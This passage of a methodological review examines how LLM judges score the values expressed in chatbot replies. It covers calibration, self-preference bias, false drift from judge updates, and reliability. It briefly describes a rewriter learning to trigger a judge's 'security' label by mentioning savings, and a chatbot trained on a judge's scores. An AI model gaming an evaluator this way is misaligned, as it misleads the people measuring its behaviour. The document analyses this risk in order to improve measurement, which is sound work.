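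Researchers can do the same with a judge. Suppose people read 100 replies that the judge marked as supporting security and confirm 80 of them. They also read 100 replies that it left unmarked and find support for security in 10. If the judge then marks 400 of 1,000 new replies, the best estimate of the number that support security is 400 × 0.8 + 600 × 0.1 = 380. This estimate depends partly on what people found when they read the replies, and not only on the judge's marks.

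Romanchuk and Bondar's definition seems to allow calibration as a solution, although they reject it. They count new observations as real support, and people's labels are new observations about how often the judge is wrong. They also limit their theorem to systems that don't distinguish tools that observe from tools that generate text. A researcher who treats scores as unverified claims until people have checked a sample doesn't assume that every tool result is an observation.

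Nobody has checked the particular reply that the judge scores next, so calibration only works if that reply is similar to the texts in the checked sample. Error rates measured on career advice may not hold for replies about religion, for another subject model or for a new version of the judge. Every calibrated instrument has such limits. They are a reason to check new kinds of text, but they do not prove that the scoring is circular.

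### Which forms does calibration answer?

Calibration usually means comparing a judge's scores with people's labels on a sample of replies. This comparison addresses some forms of circularity much better than others.

| Form of circularity | Do people's labels on replies answer it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude names the values in Claude's conversations | Yes, if people label without seeing Claude's answers | A check for values that Claude left out |
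| Language models choose the reference labels | Yes | Scoring the judge against people's labels instead |
| GPT-4o writes the questions and scores the answers | Only for the scoring | People who write or check the questions |
| Language models assign survey questions to values | No | Evidence about the survey questions themselves |
| The judge guides the rewriting and scores the result | Only if people label the rewritten replies | New labels whenever the system changes |

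Specialists in Schwartz's theory could label all 242 survey questions without help from language models. A stronger test would give the same people both the survey and one of Schwartz's questionnaires. If the question about friends measures stimulation, people who call their friends very important should also score higher on stimulation in Schwartz's questionnaire. If they score higher on benevolence instead, the five models were wrong, even though they agreed.

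Rewriting is the hardest case because it can make an earlier calibration out of date. Ulurmak and Kurban build their survey around Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose people confirm 80% of a judge's security labels on ordinary advice. If a rewriter then learns to trigger the label by mentioning savings, it will produce many more replies that the judge mislabels, and the 80% will no longer apply. The same could happen if a developer trains a chatbot on a judge's scores and then uses that judge to measure how the chatbot's values have changed.

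## Do judges favour text like their own when they score values?

Most evidence on this question comes from quality ratings. There, self-preference means that a judge rates its own outputs higher than their quality warrants.

### Why a raw gap proves little

Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average score of 8 out of 10 and other models' answers an average of 7. The judge may be biased, or its answers may be better.

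In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rated its own answers slightly too low. It preferred them to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers 52.3% of the time, while a panel of three other models preferred them 54.5% of the time. Comparing Qwen's judgments only with Llama's would misleadingly suggest that Qwen slightly favoured its own answers, because Llama preferred them 50.0% of the time.

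Chen and colleagues treat the panel's verdict as a gold judgment, meaning a stand-in for true quality, and subtract it from the judge's own verdict:

$$\text{DBG} = w_{\text{judge}} - w_{\text{gold}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of comparisons that the judge's own answers win. Qwen's DBG score in this example is −2.2 percentage points. The panel (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons. It is therefore a rough standard, and its mistakes can look like bias in the judge.

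Small models had the highest DBG scores. The smallest version of Qwen2.5-Instruct, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1.

However, a judge can get a high DBG score by guessing. If its own answers should win 8% of the time but it picks winners at random, they will win 50% of the time. Its DBG score is then 42 points, even though it doesn't favour its own answers.

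### Separating favouritism from poor judging

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control to distinguish self-preference from poor judging. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a competing answer and measured how often the judge still voted for its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the competitor. If the judge votes for that answer as often as it voted for its own, the errors are due to poor judging rather than self-preference.

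They reran four earlier studies with this control, on 37,448 comparisons. On average, poor judging explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The smallest Qwen2.5 model voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and for other models' inferior answers almost exactly as often, so its huge DBG score probably came from guessing. On news summaries, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's.

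Some self-preference remained, and on everyday instructions it grew with model size. The extra votes for a judge's own inferior answers rose from 4.9 points in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 11.9 points in the 32-billion-parameter version. Chen and colleagues had found that self-preference shrank with model size on the same kind of instructions. Both findings can be right, because guessing inflates the DBG scores of small models and the control removes that inflation.

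A judge might also vote for its own wrong answer because it repeats the mistake when judging. Roytburg and colleagues checked this using only other models' answers that contained the same mistake, and got consistent but less precise results.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers that were about equally good. Twenty models answered 100 instructions, and GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other.

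Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. A choice counted only if the model made it both times. The baseline was how often the model chose a given answer when neither answer was its own.

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. Asking the strongly biased models to compare the answers on five separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%.

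Yang and colleagues' baseline probably doesn't remove the effect of a judge's taste in style, although they say it does. Their formula counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the one to be chosen. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict, whatever style it prefers. A judge that likes bullet points and writes them will still choose its own answers more often than the baseline.

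*Play Favorites* (2025) acknowledges a similar problem with its own method, which compares judges' scores with people's. If a judge prefers longer answers and people don't, the method may count that preference as self-bias, even though the judge would also favour other models that wrote long answers.

### What happens when the judge is told who wrote the text

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a prewritten set of 200. Each model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them.

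Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections 4.88 on average and other models' selections 3.79. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to adjust for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections. After this adjustment, judges favoured their own selections by an average of 0.18 points, which fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

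In a second experiment, the prompt described a selection either as "your own selection" or as coming from "another language model". Half of these labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, whichever model had made the selection. For research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

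Prompts for value scoring should therefore not identify who wrote the text. This precaution is easy and matters most when a study compares the judge's own replies with those of other models.

### Yes/no criteria are the closest comparison

A value judge often answers yes or no to a single question, such as whether a reply expresses security. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied self-preference in this format. For criteria that an answer fails, it compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 between the two rates means no self-preference.

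A computer program can check some of the criteria, such as "no commas". On these, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On medical conversations, some criteria concern tone, which no program can check, so a majority vote of five models served as the correct answer. The ratios there ranged from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.54 for GPT-5.

Judges showed much less self-preference when they applied yes/no criteria than when they chose between two answers. Self-preference may therefore affect value scores more when judges choose which of two replies expresses more security, as in the prompt Han and colleagues used, than when they assess one reply at a time. Majority votes by judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

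The direction of the bias can also change with the task. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose other models' answers over its own. But when Pombal and colleagues had it check code, it was 1.78 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in an unrelated model's. A judge's self-preference when rating quality is therefore a poor guide to whether it will favour its own text when scoring values.

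### How this could affect value scores

A judge favours a text in a quality rating by giving it a higher score. Value scores don't work this way, because a 5 for power doesn't mean the text is good. The equivalent bias would be for a judge to find different values in its own text than in someone else's text with the same content.

Judges could favour text like their own because its phrasing is familiar. Chatbots often state values outright, as in "It's important to protect your family's financial stability." A person might make the same point by writing "My cousin tried that and lost his flat." A judge that mostly writes sentences like the first may detect the value of security there but miss it in the second.

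A judge could also overrate familiar text on the values its training rewarded. If its training rewarded kindness, it might give a high benevolence score to any reply that sounds like a helpful assistant. This would raise benevolence scores but not power scores, so centring the scores wouldn't remove the bias. The bias could also lower a score, as with the chatbot that treats its own caution about money as good sense rather than a value.

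The effect may be smaller when judges score values than when they rate quality, because the judge doesn't have to pick a winner and a precise definition leaves less room for a general liking of the text to affect the answer. Chae and colleagues also found that judges didn't, on average, prefer their own selections when they didn't know whose they were. The models' habits were still recognisable enough for a simple classifier to identify which of the ten had made a selection 50.7% of the time.

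But every selection in that experiment used the same prewritten sentences, so it couldn't test the effect of familiar phrasing. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that phrasing matters, at least for quality. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote two models' answers in the same "attractive" style, Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

### The nearest evidence on values

*Lessons Without Borders?* (April 2026) had two models judge the values in story morals written by people and by the same two models. The researchers translated plot summaries of 14 novels into 14 languages each and had three people write a moral for every version, which gave 588 human morals. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 196 each.

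The same two models then marked which of Schwartz's ten values each moral expressed. (The main text names GPT-4o as one of the judges, but the appendix names o4-mini, another OpenAI model.) Both judges more often assigned no value to human morals than to model-written ones, and the gap was much larger for GPT-4o.

Adding up the published percentages for the ten values gives the average number of values that each judge found per moral:

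| Author of the moral | GPT-4o as judge | Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.83 | 2.41 |
| GPT-4o | 1.74 | 2.91 |
| Gemini | 1.21 | 2.82 |

Both judges, GPT-4o and Gemini, found the most values in GPT-4o's morals. But GPT-4o found 0.53 more values in its own morals than in Gemini's, while Gemini found only 0.09 more in GPT-4o's than in its own. This difference could mean that one or both judges found extra values in their own morals.

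The apparent self-preference could also come from how strict the judges were. GPT-4o marked about 11% of all possible labels and Gemini about 26%. That difference accounts for nearly all of the 14.7% of labels on which they disagreed, so most disagreements were values that Gemini marked and GPT-4o didn't. A strict judge marks values mainly where the moral is explicit, while a lenient judge also marks them where it is vague. If GPT-4o wrote more explicit morals than Gemini, the table would look much the same without any self-preference.

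### Why agreement on the human–model gap doesn't settle its cause

Both judges found more values in the model-written morals than in the human ones. The simplest explanation is that they do express more values. One person's moral for a detective story was "Even experienced detectives can make mistakes", while GPT-4o's moral for the same story was "Justice ultimately prevails, and wrongdoing will inevitably pay the corresponding price." The human moral is an observation that arguably expresses none of Schwartz's values, but GPT-4o's explicitly appeals to justice, which belongs to universalism.

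The instructions encouraged this difference, because the prompt told the models to reflect values that are "important and widely accepted" in the reader's culture, while people only had to write the story's central lesson. The researchers also replaced about 12% of the human morals because they closely resembled model output and might have been written with AI. This may have removed some genuine human morals that stated values the way models do. Including the discarded morals didn't change the study's results on similarity of meaning, but the researchers don't report the same check for the value labels.

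Alternatively, both judges may detect values more easily in the kind of prose that language models write. GPT-4o and Gemini write alike in some ways. For the detective story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals and 7 of Gemini's. If both judges respond to such wording and miss values that people express less directly, both sets of scores will show a gap. Because the judges would share this error, their agreement can't reveal it.

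The results for individual values don't show which of these explanations is right. Gemini didn't find more of every value in model-written text. It found tradition in 11.1% of the human morals, but in only 3.1% of GPT-4o's and 7.7% of its own, and it also found more hedonism and power in the human morals. The models may have written mostly about widely approved values, as the prompt asked, or Gemini may have read those values into the models' morals but not into people's.

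No human labelled the morals for values, so there is no independent standard for checking which judge was more accurate. The researchers therefore warn against treating the judges' labels as correct answers and say that human annotation would help.

### A design that could separate the explanations

A crossed design has every judge score texts by every author, and has people label the same texts without knowing who wrote them. Suppose two judges, A and B, score security from 0 to 6. Each has also written some of the texts, and the invented averages are:

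| Author | Human readers | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Model A | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Model B | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Judge B scores model A's texts 1.4 points higher than texts written by people. The human readers' scores show that 1.0 of those points reflects a real difference between the texts, and the other 0.4 comes from the judge. Without the readers' scores, we could not tell how much of the gap came from each.

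Subtracting the readers' scores from the judges' scores separates three effects. Judge A scores everything 0.5 too high. Both judges add 0.4 to any text written by a model, and each adds another 0.4 to its own. In general, for judge $j$, author $a$ and text $t$,

$$s_{jat} - h_{at} = c_j + m \cdot [a \text{ is a model}] + o \cdot [a = j] + \text{error}$$

where $s$ is the judge's score and $h$ is the average score from human readers. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The strictness of each judge is $c_j$, the shared tilt towards model-written text is $m$, and the extra effect of a judge's own text is $o$. A real study would estimate these separately for each value, since a judge might add benevolence to its own text and leave power unchanged. It should also let $o$ differ between judges, because the quality studies found biases in both directions.

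Comparing judges with one another can help estimate $o$, but separating $m$ from a real difference between the texts requires the human labels.

The texts should also have matched content. Researchers could give people and models the same notes for the bakery reply (keep the job, the family depends on the salary, save six months of expenses) and have each write the advice in their own words. If a judge scores its own version higher on security than the others, and human readers don't, the wording is the likely cause. The study should also include ordinary, unmatched replies, because matching removes real differences in the advice people and models would give.

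*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* points out that a mismatch with a single human label doesn't show that the judge is wrong, so each text needs several human readers. Their mistakes won't create a false difference between authors if the mistakes are unrelated to who wrote the text.

But readers may also favour model-written text. In a survey from the story-moral study, people consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to human-written ones. If polished prose also makes readers see more values in a text, subtracting their scores from the judges' will hide the same bias in the judges. Matched content would help here too, by showing whether readers' scores change with the wording.

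Researchers should use judges from several model families and separately analyse texts written by models closely related to a judge. They should choose the judges before seeing any scores. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that someone who knows where the judges come from could assemble a panel that favours one model family.

An easier first step would be to have people label a few hundred of the existing story morals without knowing who wrote them. If they also labelled far more of the human-written morals than the model-written ones as expressing no value, most of the gap would probably come from the texts. If they found values about equally often in both groups, the judges would be the more likely cause.

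## How can scores change when the expressed values have not?

If a judge scores every model-written text 0.4 too high, last year's and this year's scores are both 0.4 too high, and subtracting one from the other removes the error. False drift appears when something other than the expressed values changes between the two measurements.

Suppose a chatbot's average security score over many replies rises from 3 last year to 5 this year. We can write the change as a sum of five parts:

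$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = \Delta_{\text{values}} + \Delta_{\text{judge}} + \Delta_{\text{prompts}} + \Delta_{\text{style}} + \Delta_{\text{noise}}$$

| Part | Example | Invented amount |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed values | The new chatbot advises more people to keep a steady job | 0.5 |
| Judge | The provider updates the judge, which now labels any mention of savings as security | 0.6 |
| Prompts or topics | More users ask about mortgages and fewer about holidays | 0.4 |
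| Style | Replies grow longer, and the judge finds security in the extra sentences where readers don't | 0.3 |
| Sampling noise | This year's sample happens to include several unusually cautious replies | 0.2 |

Researchers see only the total. If the new chatbot expressed less security than the old one (−0.5) and the judge's part were 1.6, the two scores would still be 3 and 5.

The sum is also a simplification, because the parts can affect one another. An updated judge might score last year's replies 0.6 higher than the old judge did, but this year's longer replies 0.9 higher, so the change we attribute to the judge depends on which replies we use to measure it.

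### Updates to the judge

Companies that offer judge models over the internet can update them without notice. To simulate such an update, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had Gemini 3.5 Flash rescore about 1,500 chatbot answers and 1,500 summaries that Gemini 3.1 Pro had already scored for quality. Nearly all the average ratings rose, by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter scoring prompt changed ratings more, lowering them by up to 0.15 for answers and 0.23 for summaries. On a 0–6 scale, a fall of 0.15 would be about 0.9 points.

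The stricter prompt didn't affect all the ratings equally. For chatbot answers, the helpfulness rating fell by 0.152, while the verbosity rating rose by 0.025. Even after centring the five ratings, helpfulness would have appeared to fall by 0.08 and verbosity to rise by 0.10, although the answers hadn't changed. If an update affects a judge's ratings of values in the same uneven way, it will change the shape of a value profile as well as its level.

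A newer version of a judge model can be stricter or more lenient than the older one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of several models score the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, but Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by 0.33.

A judge can also change without much change in its average score. Gemma 4 was slightly stricter than Gemma 3 overall, by an amount that chance could explain. But it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. A value judge that changed like this could lower one chatbot's security score and raise another's.

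The new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different explanation for each one, so someone who read only the explanations might have missed the problem. Such a judge would hide real drift, because very different replies would get the same score. The new version could still tell good code from bad, and rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of its proposal scores. Neither Li nor Zhang and Yang scored values, so a researcher who replaces a value judge has to test the new one on texts that express values.

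Scores can change even when the judge model's name stays the same. Tan (2026), in *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to score street photographs from 0 to 10 on twelve qualities, such as how safe or wealthy a street looks. Identical requests sent two months apart gave scores that differed by 0.58 points on average. When Tan repeated requests within the second round, the scores differed by only 0.24. Tan couldn't establish the cause. The service that passed on the requests used several Google servers, and Tan had no record of which one handled the first round.

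### Changes in prompts and topics

Suppose a chatbot's advice scores an average of 5 for security when users ask about money and 2 when they ask about travel. If a third of users ask about money and the rest ask about travel, the overall average is 3. If two thirds ask about money, the average rises to 4, even though the chatbot would answer each question exactly as before. This isn't drift, which means a change under comparable conditions. A similar rise could follow if the developer told the same model to mention financial risks in every reply.

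A change of topic can also affect the judge's accuracy. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how a judge can come to agree less with people as the cases it scores change, even if the judge stays the same. For example, a judge that labels any mention of savings as security will make more mistakes as more users ask about money. *PromptOps* calls this loss of agreement "judge drift", while Li uses the term for a change in how the judge scores.

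*Bridging Systems* (2023) similarly warns that measures of social division on online platforms can become hard to compare over time when a platform's users change or the program that classifies posts is updated.

### Longer and more hedged replies

A longer reply gives the judge more chances to find a value by mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly detects the value "security" in 2% of sentences, and marks a whole reply as expressing security if it detects it in any sentence. If the errors are independent, it will wrongly mark about 10% of replies with five sentences and 26% of replies with fifteen. Security will then seem more common when the chatbot's replies get longer, even if the values they express haven't changed.

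Chetvergov and colleagues found no link between the length of a text and whether a model labelled it correctly. But they used short texts with one label each, so the result doesn't rule out this problem with long replies that can receive several labels.

Hedging may have the opposite effect. Last year's chatbot wrote, "Keep the job for now." This year's might write, "It may be worth keeping the job for now, though only you can weigh the risks." ValueJudge might give the first reply +1 for security but treat the second as uncommitted and give it 0. If human readers still take the second reply as advice to stay, the judge has mistaken a change in manner for a change in values. But if they feel freer to leave the job, the second reply does express security less strongly. We can't tell which is true from the scores alone.

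Gradual changes in style are especially easy to mistake for drift. Tan's street photographs became sharper, brighter and higher in contrast over the years. Scores also rose for streets that had seen no redevelopment, by 0.028 points for each year between two photographs. After Tan accounted for measurable changes in the images, the rise was 0.018 points a year. The remaining rise may come from small real changes, such as fresh paint, or from other improvements in the images.

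### How confused labels shrink or create drift

A judge that never changes can still distort a real change in values. Consider only replies that express either universalism or benevolence, and let $u$ be the true share that express universalism. The judge labels a fraction $a$ of the universalism replies as benevolence, and a fraction $b$ of the benevolence replies as universalism. The share it labels universalism is then

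$$m = u(1-a) + (1-u)b = b + (1-a-b)\,u$$

If the error rates stay the same, a change in the true share appears in the scores as

$$\Delta m = (1-a-b)\,\Delta u$$

In the study of Russian texts, the average rates were $a = 0.295$ and $b = 0.029$, so the multiplier is 0.676. If universalism's true share rises 10 points, from 40% to 50%, its measured share rises 6.8 points, from 29.9% to 36.7%.

The models also mistook universalism for values other than benevolence, and correctly identified only 47.5% of the universalism texts. Counting all these errors across the ten values lowers the multiplier to about 0.46, assuming the mix of the other nine values stays the same. A 10-point change then appears as 4.6 points.

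With some judges, most of the change would not show in the scores. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, $a$ was 0.80, so a 10-point change would appear as only 1.7 points if $b$ were still 0.029. If $a$ and $b$ added up to 1, the scores would not change at all, and if they added up to more than 1, a rise would appear as a fall.

Now suppose a researcher replaces the average judge with a more accurate one, which labels universalism as benevolence only 10% of the time. The measured shares would be:

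| True share of universalism | Old judge ($a = 0.295$) | New judge ($a = 0.10$) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 29.9% | 37.7% |
| 50% | 36.7% | 46.5% |

If half of the texts express universalism, switching to a more accurate judge raises the measured share from 36.7% to 46.5%, even though the texts stay the same. This false drift of 9.8 points is larger than the 6.8 points that the old judge would show for a real 10-point change.

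A change of judge can also hide real drift. If the true share falls from 50% to 40% while the researcher switches to the new judge, the measured share rises from 36.7% to 37.7%, so the chatbot appears to express universalism slightly more often.

Researchers who know a judge's error rates can correct for them, but the correction can go out of date too. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) shows that one common correction, when based on earlier data, underestimates any later change in the true share.

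### Why a judge can compare models but fail to track one

Suppose a judge scores many models on security with a reliability of 0.85, so 85% of the variance in the scores reflects real differences between the models and 15% is random error. A year later, the judge scores the same models again with the same reliability, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.80.

If we rescale the scores to have a variance of 1 on each occasion, the variance of the changes is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.80 = 0.40. Random error contributes 0.15 from each occasion, or 0.30 in total. The remaining 0.10 comes from real differences in how much the models changed, so the reliability of the change is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25.

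The general formula, when the variance and reliability are the same on both occasions, is

$$\rho_{\text{change}} = \frac{\rho - r}{1 - r}$$

where $\rho$ is the reliability of the scores and $r$ is the correlation between the two occasions. Subtracting removes whatever stayed the same, which here is mostly the real differences between the models, but it keeps the random errors from both years. A ranking of which models drifted most would therefore be three quarters noise.

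Mohiyeddini (2026) acknowledges in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* that changes in scores aren't always this unreliable. If some models changed a lot and others hardly at all, the correlation between occasions might be only 0.40. The reliability of the change would then be (0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.75. Changes in scores are least reliable when the true changes are small.

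Even the original reliability of 0.85 depends on which models the judge compares. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) explain in *The reliability paradox* that reliability falls when the subjects are more alike, even if the measurement error stays the same. If the models' true security scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, a reliability of 0.85 implies a typical error of 0.42 points per score. With the same error, reliability would drop to 0.48 among models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. Successive versions of one chatbot may be even more alike, which would lower reliability further.

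The formula for the reliability of change doesn't help with a single model, because it describes differences between models. It can also mislead when every model changes by the same amount. *Beyond classical metrics* points out that the reliability of change is then close to zero or undefined, even with a perfect instrument, because the changes don't differ.

Researchers can compare a change in a single model's score with the score's typical error in points. According to *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026), Lee Cronbach, whom Cronbach's alpha is named after, came to think that this error was the most important thing to report about an instrument.

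With an error of 0.42 points in each score, the difference between two scores has an error of 0.42 × √2, or about 0.59 points. A 2-point gap between two models is easy to detect because it is more than three times this error, but a 0.3-point change in one model's score is only about half the error. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) used the Reliable Change Index to decide whether individual people had improved. The index divides the change in a person's score by the error of that change, and the change counts as reliable if the result is at least 1.96 in either direction. By this standard, a model's score would have to change by about 1.2 points for the change to count as reliable.

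Tan's street scores show the same problem with real data. A single photograph measured how a street looked with moderate reliability (0.58). But the scores of two photographs of the same unchanged street differed by 0.80 points on average, compared with 1.19 for two different streets in the same city. Redevelopment detectably changed only four of the twelve qualities, by 0.2 to 0.3 points each.

Tan then looked at the tenth of comparisons with the largest combined change in those four qualities. Only one in five of these involved a redeveloped street, though that was higher than the one in twelve among all comparisons. Three quarters of the redevelopments fell outside this group.

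A chatbot's scores can vary from month to month even when the judge is reliable. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) notes that measurements that seem unstable can reflect a real change in what they measure. To find out how noisy the judge is, researchers have to rescore the same replies.

### What averaging can't remove

Averaging over many replies removes much of the noise. Suppose scores for individual replies have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 100 independent replies from each year, the standard error of the change in the average score is about 0.21 points. With 10,000 from each year, it is about 0.02 points.

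But if an update to the judge adds 0.3 to every score, it adds 0.3 to the average, however many replies are scored. This false drift is 1.4 standard errors in the small samples, which most researchers would put down to chance, and 14 in the large ones, where it seems beyond doubt. The extra replies make it almost certain that the scores changed, but they don't show why.

Confused labels also bias a measured share, and *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (2019) shows that this bias doesn't depend on the number of items. If a judge misses a value at rate $a$ and wrongly reports it at rate $b$, the errors cancel out only when the true share is $b/(a+b)$. With the rates from the Russian study, this is about 9% universalism. At a true share of 50%, the measured share is 13 points too low.

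Some errors affect only part of a sample. Streets that Google photographed in the same city and month shared part of their error in Tan's study, and their changes correlated at 0.06. For $n$ measurements that each have a standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlate with one another at $c$, the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{n}}$$

With Tan's standard deviation of 0.83 points, the standard error can't fall below 0.83 × √0.06, or about 0.2, no matter how many streets are averaged. Tan estimates that changes smaller than about 0.6 points would be undetectable without unchanged streets from the same months for comparison. Replies that a judge scores in the same batch could similarly share errors, and a small correlation between those errors could affect the standard error more than thousands of extra replies would.

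Checking the scores too often can also cause false alarms. Li simulated a monitor that tested for a change in the judge after every new observation, using the usual 5% significance level. When nothing had changed, the monitor still raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs on chatbot answers, because the small chance of a false alarm in each test added up over many tests.

### The same score must mean the same thing

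Pass rates from two years' exams are comparable only if the exams were equally hard. Psychologists have a similar condition for their tests, called measurement invariance, which requires a given score to mean the same thing on both occasions. If a reply from last year and one from this year express the value of security equally strongly, the judge should give them the same score, apart from random error.

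Mohiyeddini lists three ways in which people's answers to a questionnaire can lose this property, and a judge's scores can lose it in similar ways. People may change their internal standards, just as an updated judge may require a stronger appeal to safety before it gives a 5. They may understand a concept differently, just as a judge that used to count only physical safety as security may start to count savings too. They may also change how much weight they give to parts of a concept, just as a judge may start to treat a steady job as more important to security than savings. Comparing one score from before with one from after would not reveal any of these changes.

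Freezing the judge doesn't guarantee measurement invariance either. Last year's chatbot might have recommended savings for "financial safety", while this year's recommends them for "peace of mind". If the judge reads the second phrase as an appeal to pleasure, the security score will fall and the hedonism score will rise, although the advice is the same. Rescoring a fixed set of old replies (anchor texts) would reveal an update to the judge, but would miss this error if none of those replies contain the new phrase.

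## How well do published drift studies support their claims?

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 use a judge to measure changes in the values that language models express. Each study uses the same judge for both sides of its comparison, so a change of judge is unlikely to have caused false drift. How much the remaining errors matter depends on the size of the reported change and how the researchers calculate it.

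### Do agents take on their peers' values?

Developers often have several language model agents work together and read one another's answers. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) tested how much an agent's answers change when its peers promote a value.

The researchers used language models to write 560 yes/no questions, ten for each of the 56 values in the Schwartz Value Survey. One of the equality questions is "Should everyone have the same opportunities in society?" For each value, a yes expresses the value on seven questions and rejects it on the other three. The agent answered in up to 50 words, and the judge rated the answer from 0 (a clear no) to 10 (a clear yes). The researchers then reversed the ratings on those three questions and averaged all ten.

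The judge therefore only rates how far an answer leans towards yes, without having to recognise a value. Whether a score of 9 for equality reflects equality depends on the questions. Crowd workers checked whether a yes supports or rejects the intended value for 168 of the questions, with three people per question, and the majority agreed with the intended direction in 86.73% of cases. One of the published examples seems reversed. Liu and colleagues list a yes to "Do you feel the need to control others?" as rejecting social power, so an agent with no wish to control anyone would score high on it.

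In the main experiment, an agent reads five peers' answers to a question before giving its own. The researchers told some of the peers to endorse or reject the value strongly, and varied the pressure across 11 versions of the setup. They then fitted a straight line:

$$y = \beta\bar{x} + c$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the peers' average score and $y$ is the agent's own. A slope $\beta$ of 0.4 means the agent's score rises by 0.4 points for each one-point rise in the peers' average. Averaged over the 56 values, $\beta$ was 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.56 for Qwen3-8B, 0.45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B. Agents prompted to give great weight to others' views generally had a higher $\beta$, as they should if $\beta$ measures susceptibility.

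### Which judge errors affect the slope?

A judge that scores everything too high by the same amount $b$ doesn't change $\beta$. It adds $b$ to the peers' average and to the agent's score, and the line becomes

$$y + b = \beta(\bar{x} + b) + c + b(1-\beta)$$

Only the constant at the end differs. Reversed questions do less harm than one might expect, for a similar reason. If the agent follows its peers equally on every question, reversed questions shrink the ranges of the peers' averages and the agent's scores in the same proportion. But they still distort the raw scores for a value.

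Errors that grow with the pressure from peers are another matter. Suppose hostile peers lead an agent to write, "Many people would say equality doesn't matter, but I think it does." A judge might mark this down for the opening clause, although a reader would see a clear yes. If the error in the agent's score changes by $g$ for each point of $\bar{x}$, then

$$y + g\bar{x} = (\beta + g)\bar{x} + c$$

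and the error becomes part of the slope. With $g = 0.1$, a true slope of 0.3 would appear as 0.4. That is about the gap between Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o.

Liu and colleagues checked their judge more thoroughly than most studies do. They scored 1,120 answers with 24 variants of the judge, using two models (GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B), three randomness settings, and original or reworded questions and answers. Agreement across the variants, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.85. Two people also scored 224 answers, and the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.833 with theirs. The two people agreed with each other almost perfectly (weighted kappa 0.95).

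People agree far less when they label values in social media posts. Deciding whether an answer means yes is much easier, so these checks support the judge's reading of the answers but don't test the value content of the questions.

The paper also notes that the judge variants typically differed by only 0.58 points on an answer, much less than the changes that peers caused. This addresses random noise but not error that varies with the pressure, because none of the checks compares the judge's accuracy on answers given under weak and strong pressure. Qwen3-8B also appears to have been both the main judge and the main subject model, so it would have been scoring its own answers.

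### How stable is the ranking of values?

One of the study's main claims is that some values are more resistant to peer influence than others. For Qwen3-8B, the average $\beta$ was 0.45 for universalism and benevolence together, compared with 0.61 to 0.62 for Schwartz's other three groups of values.

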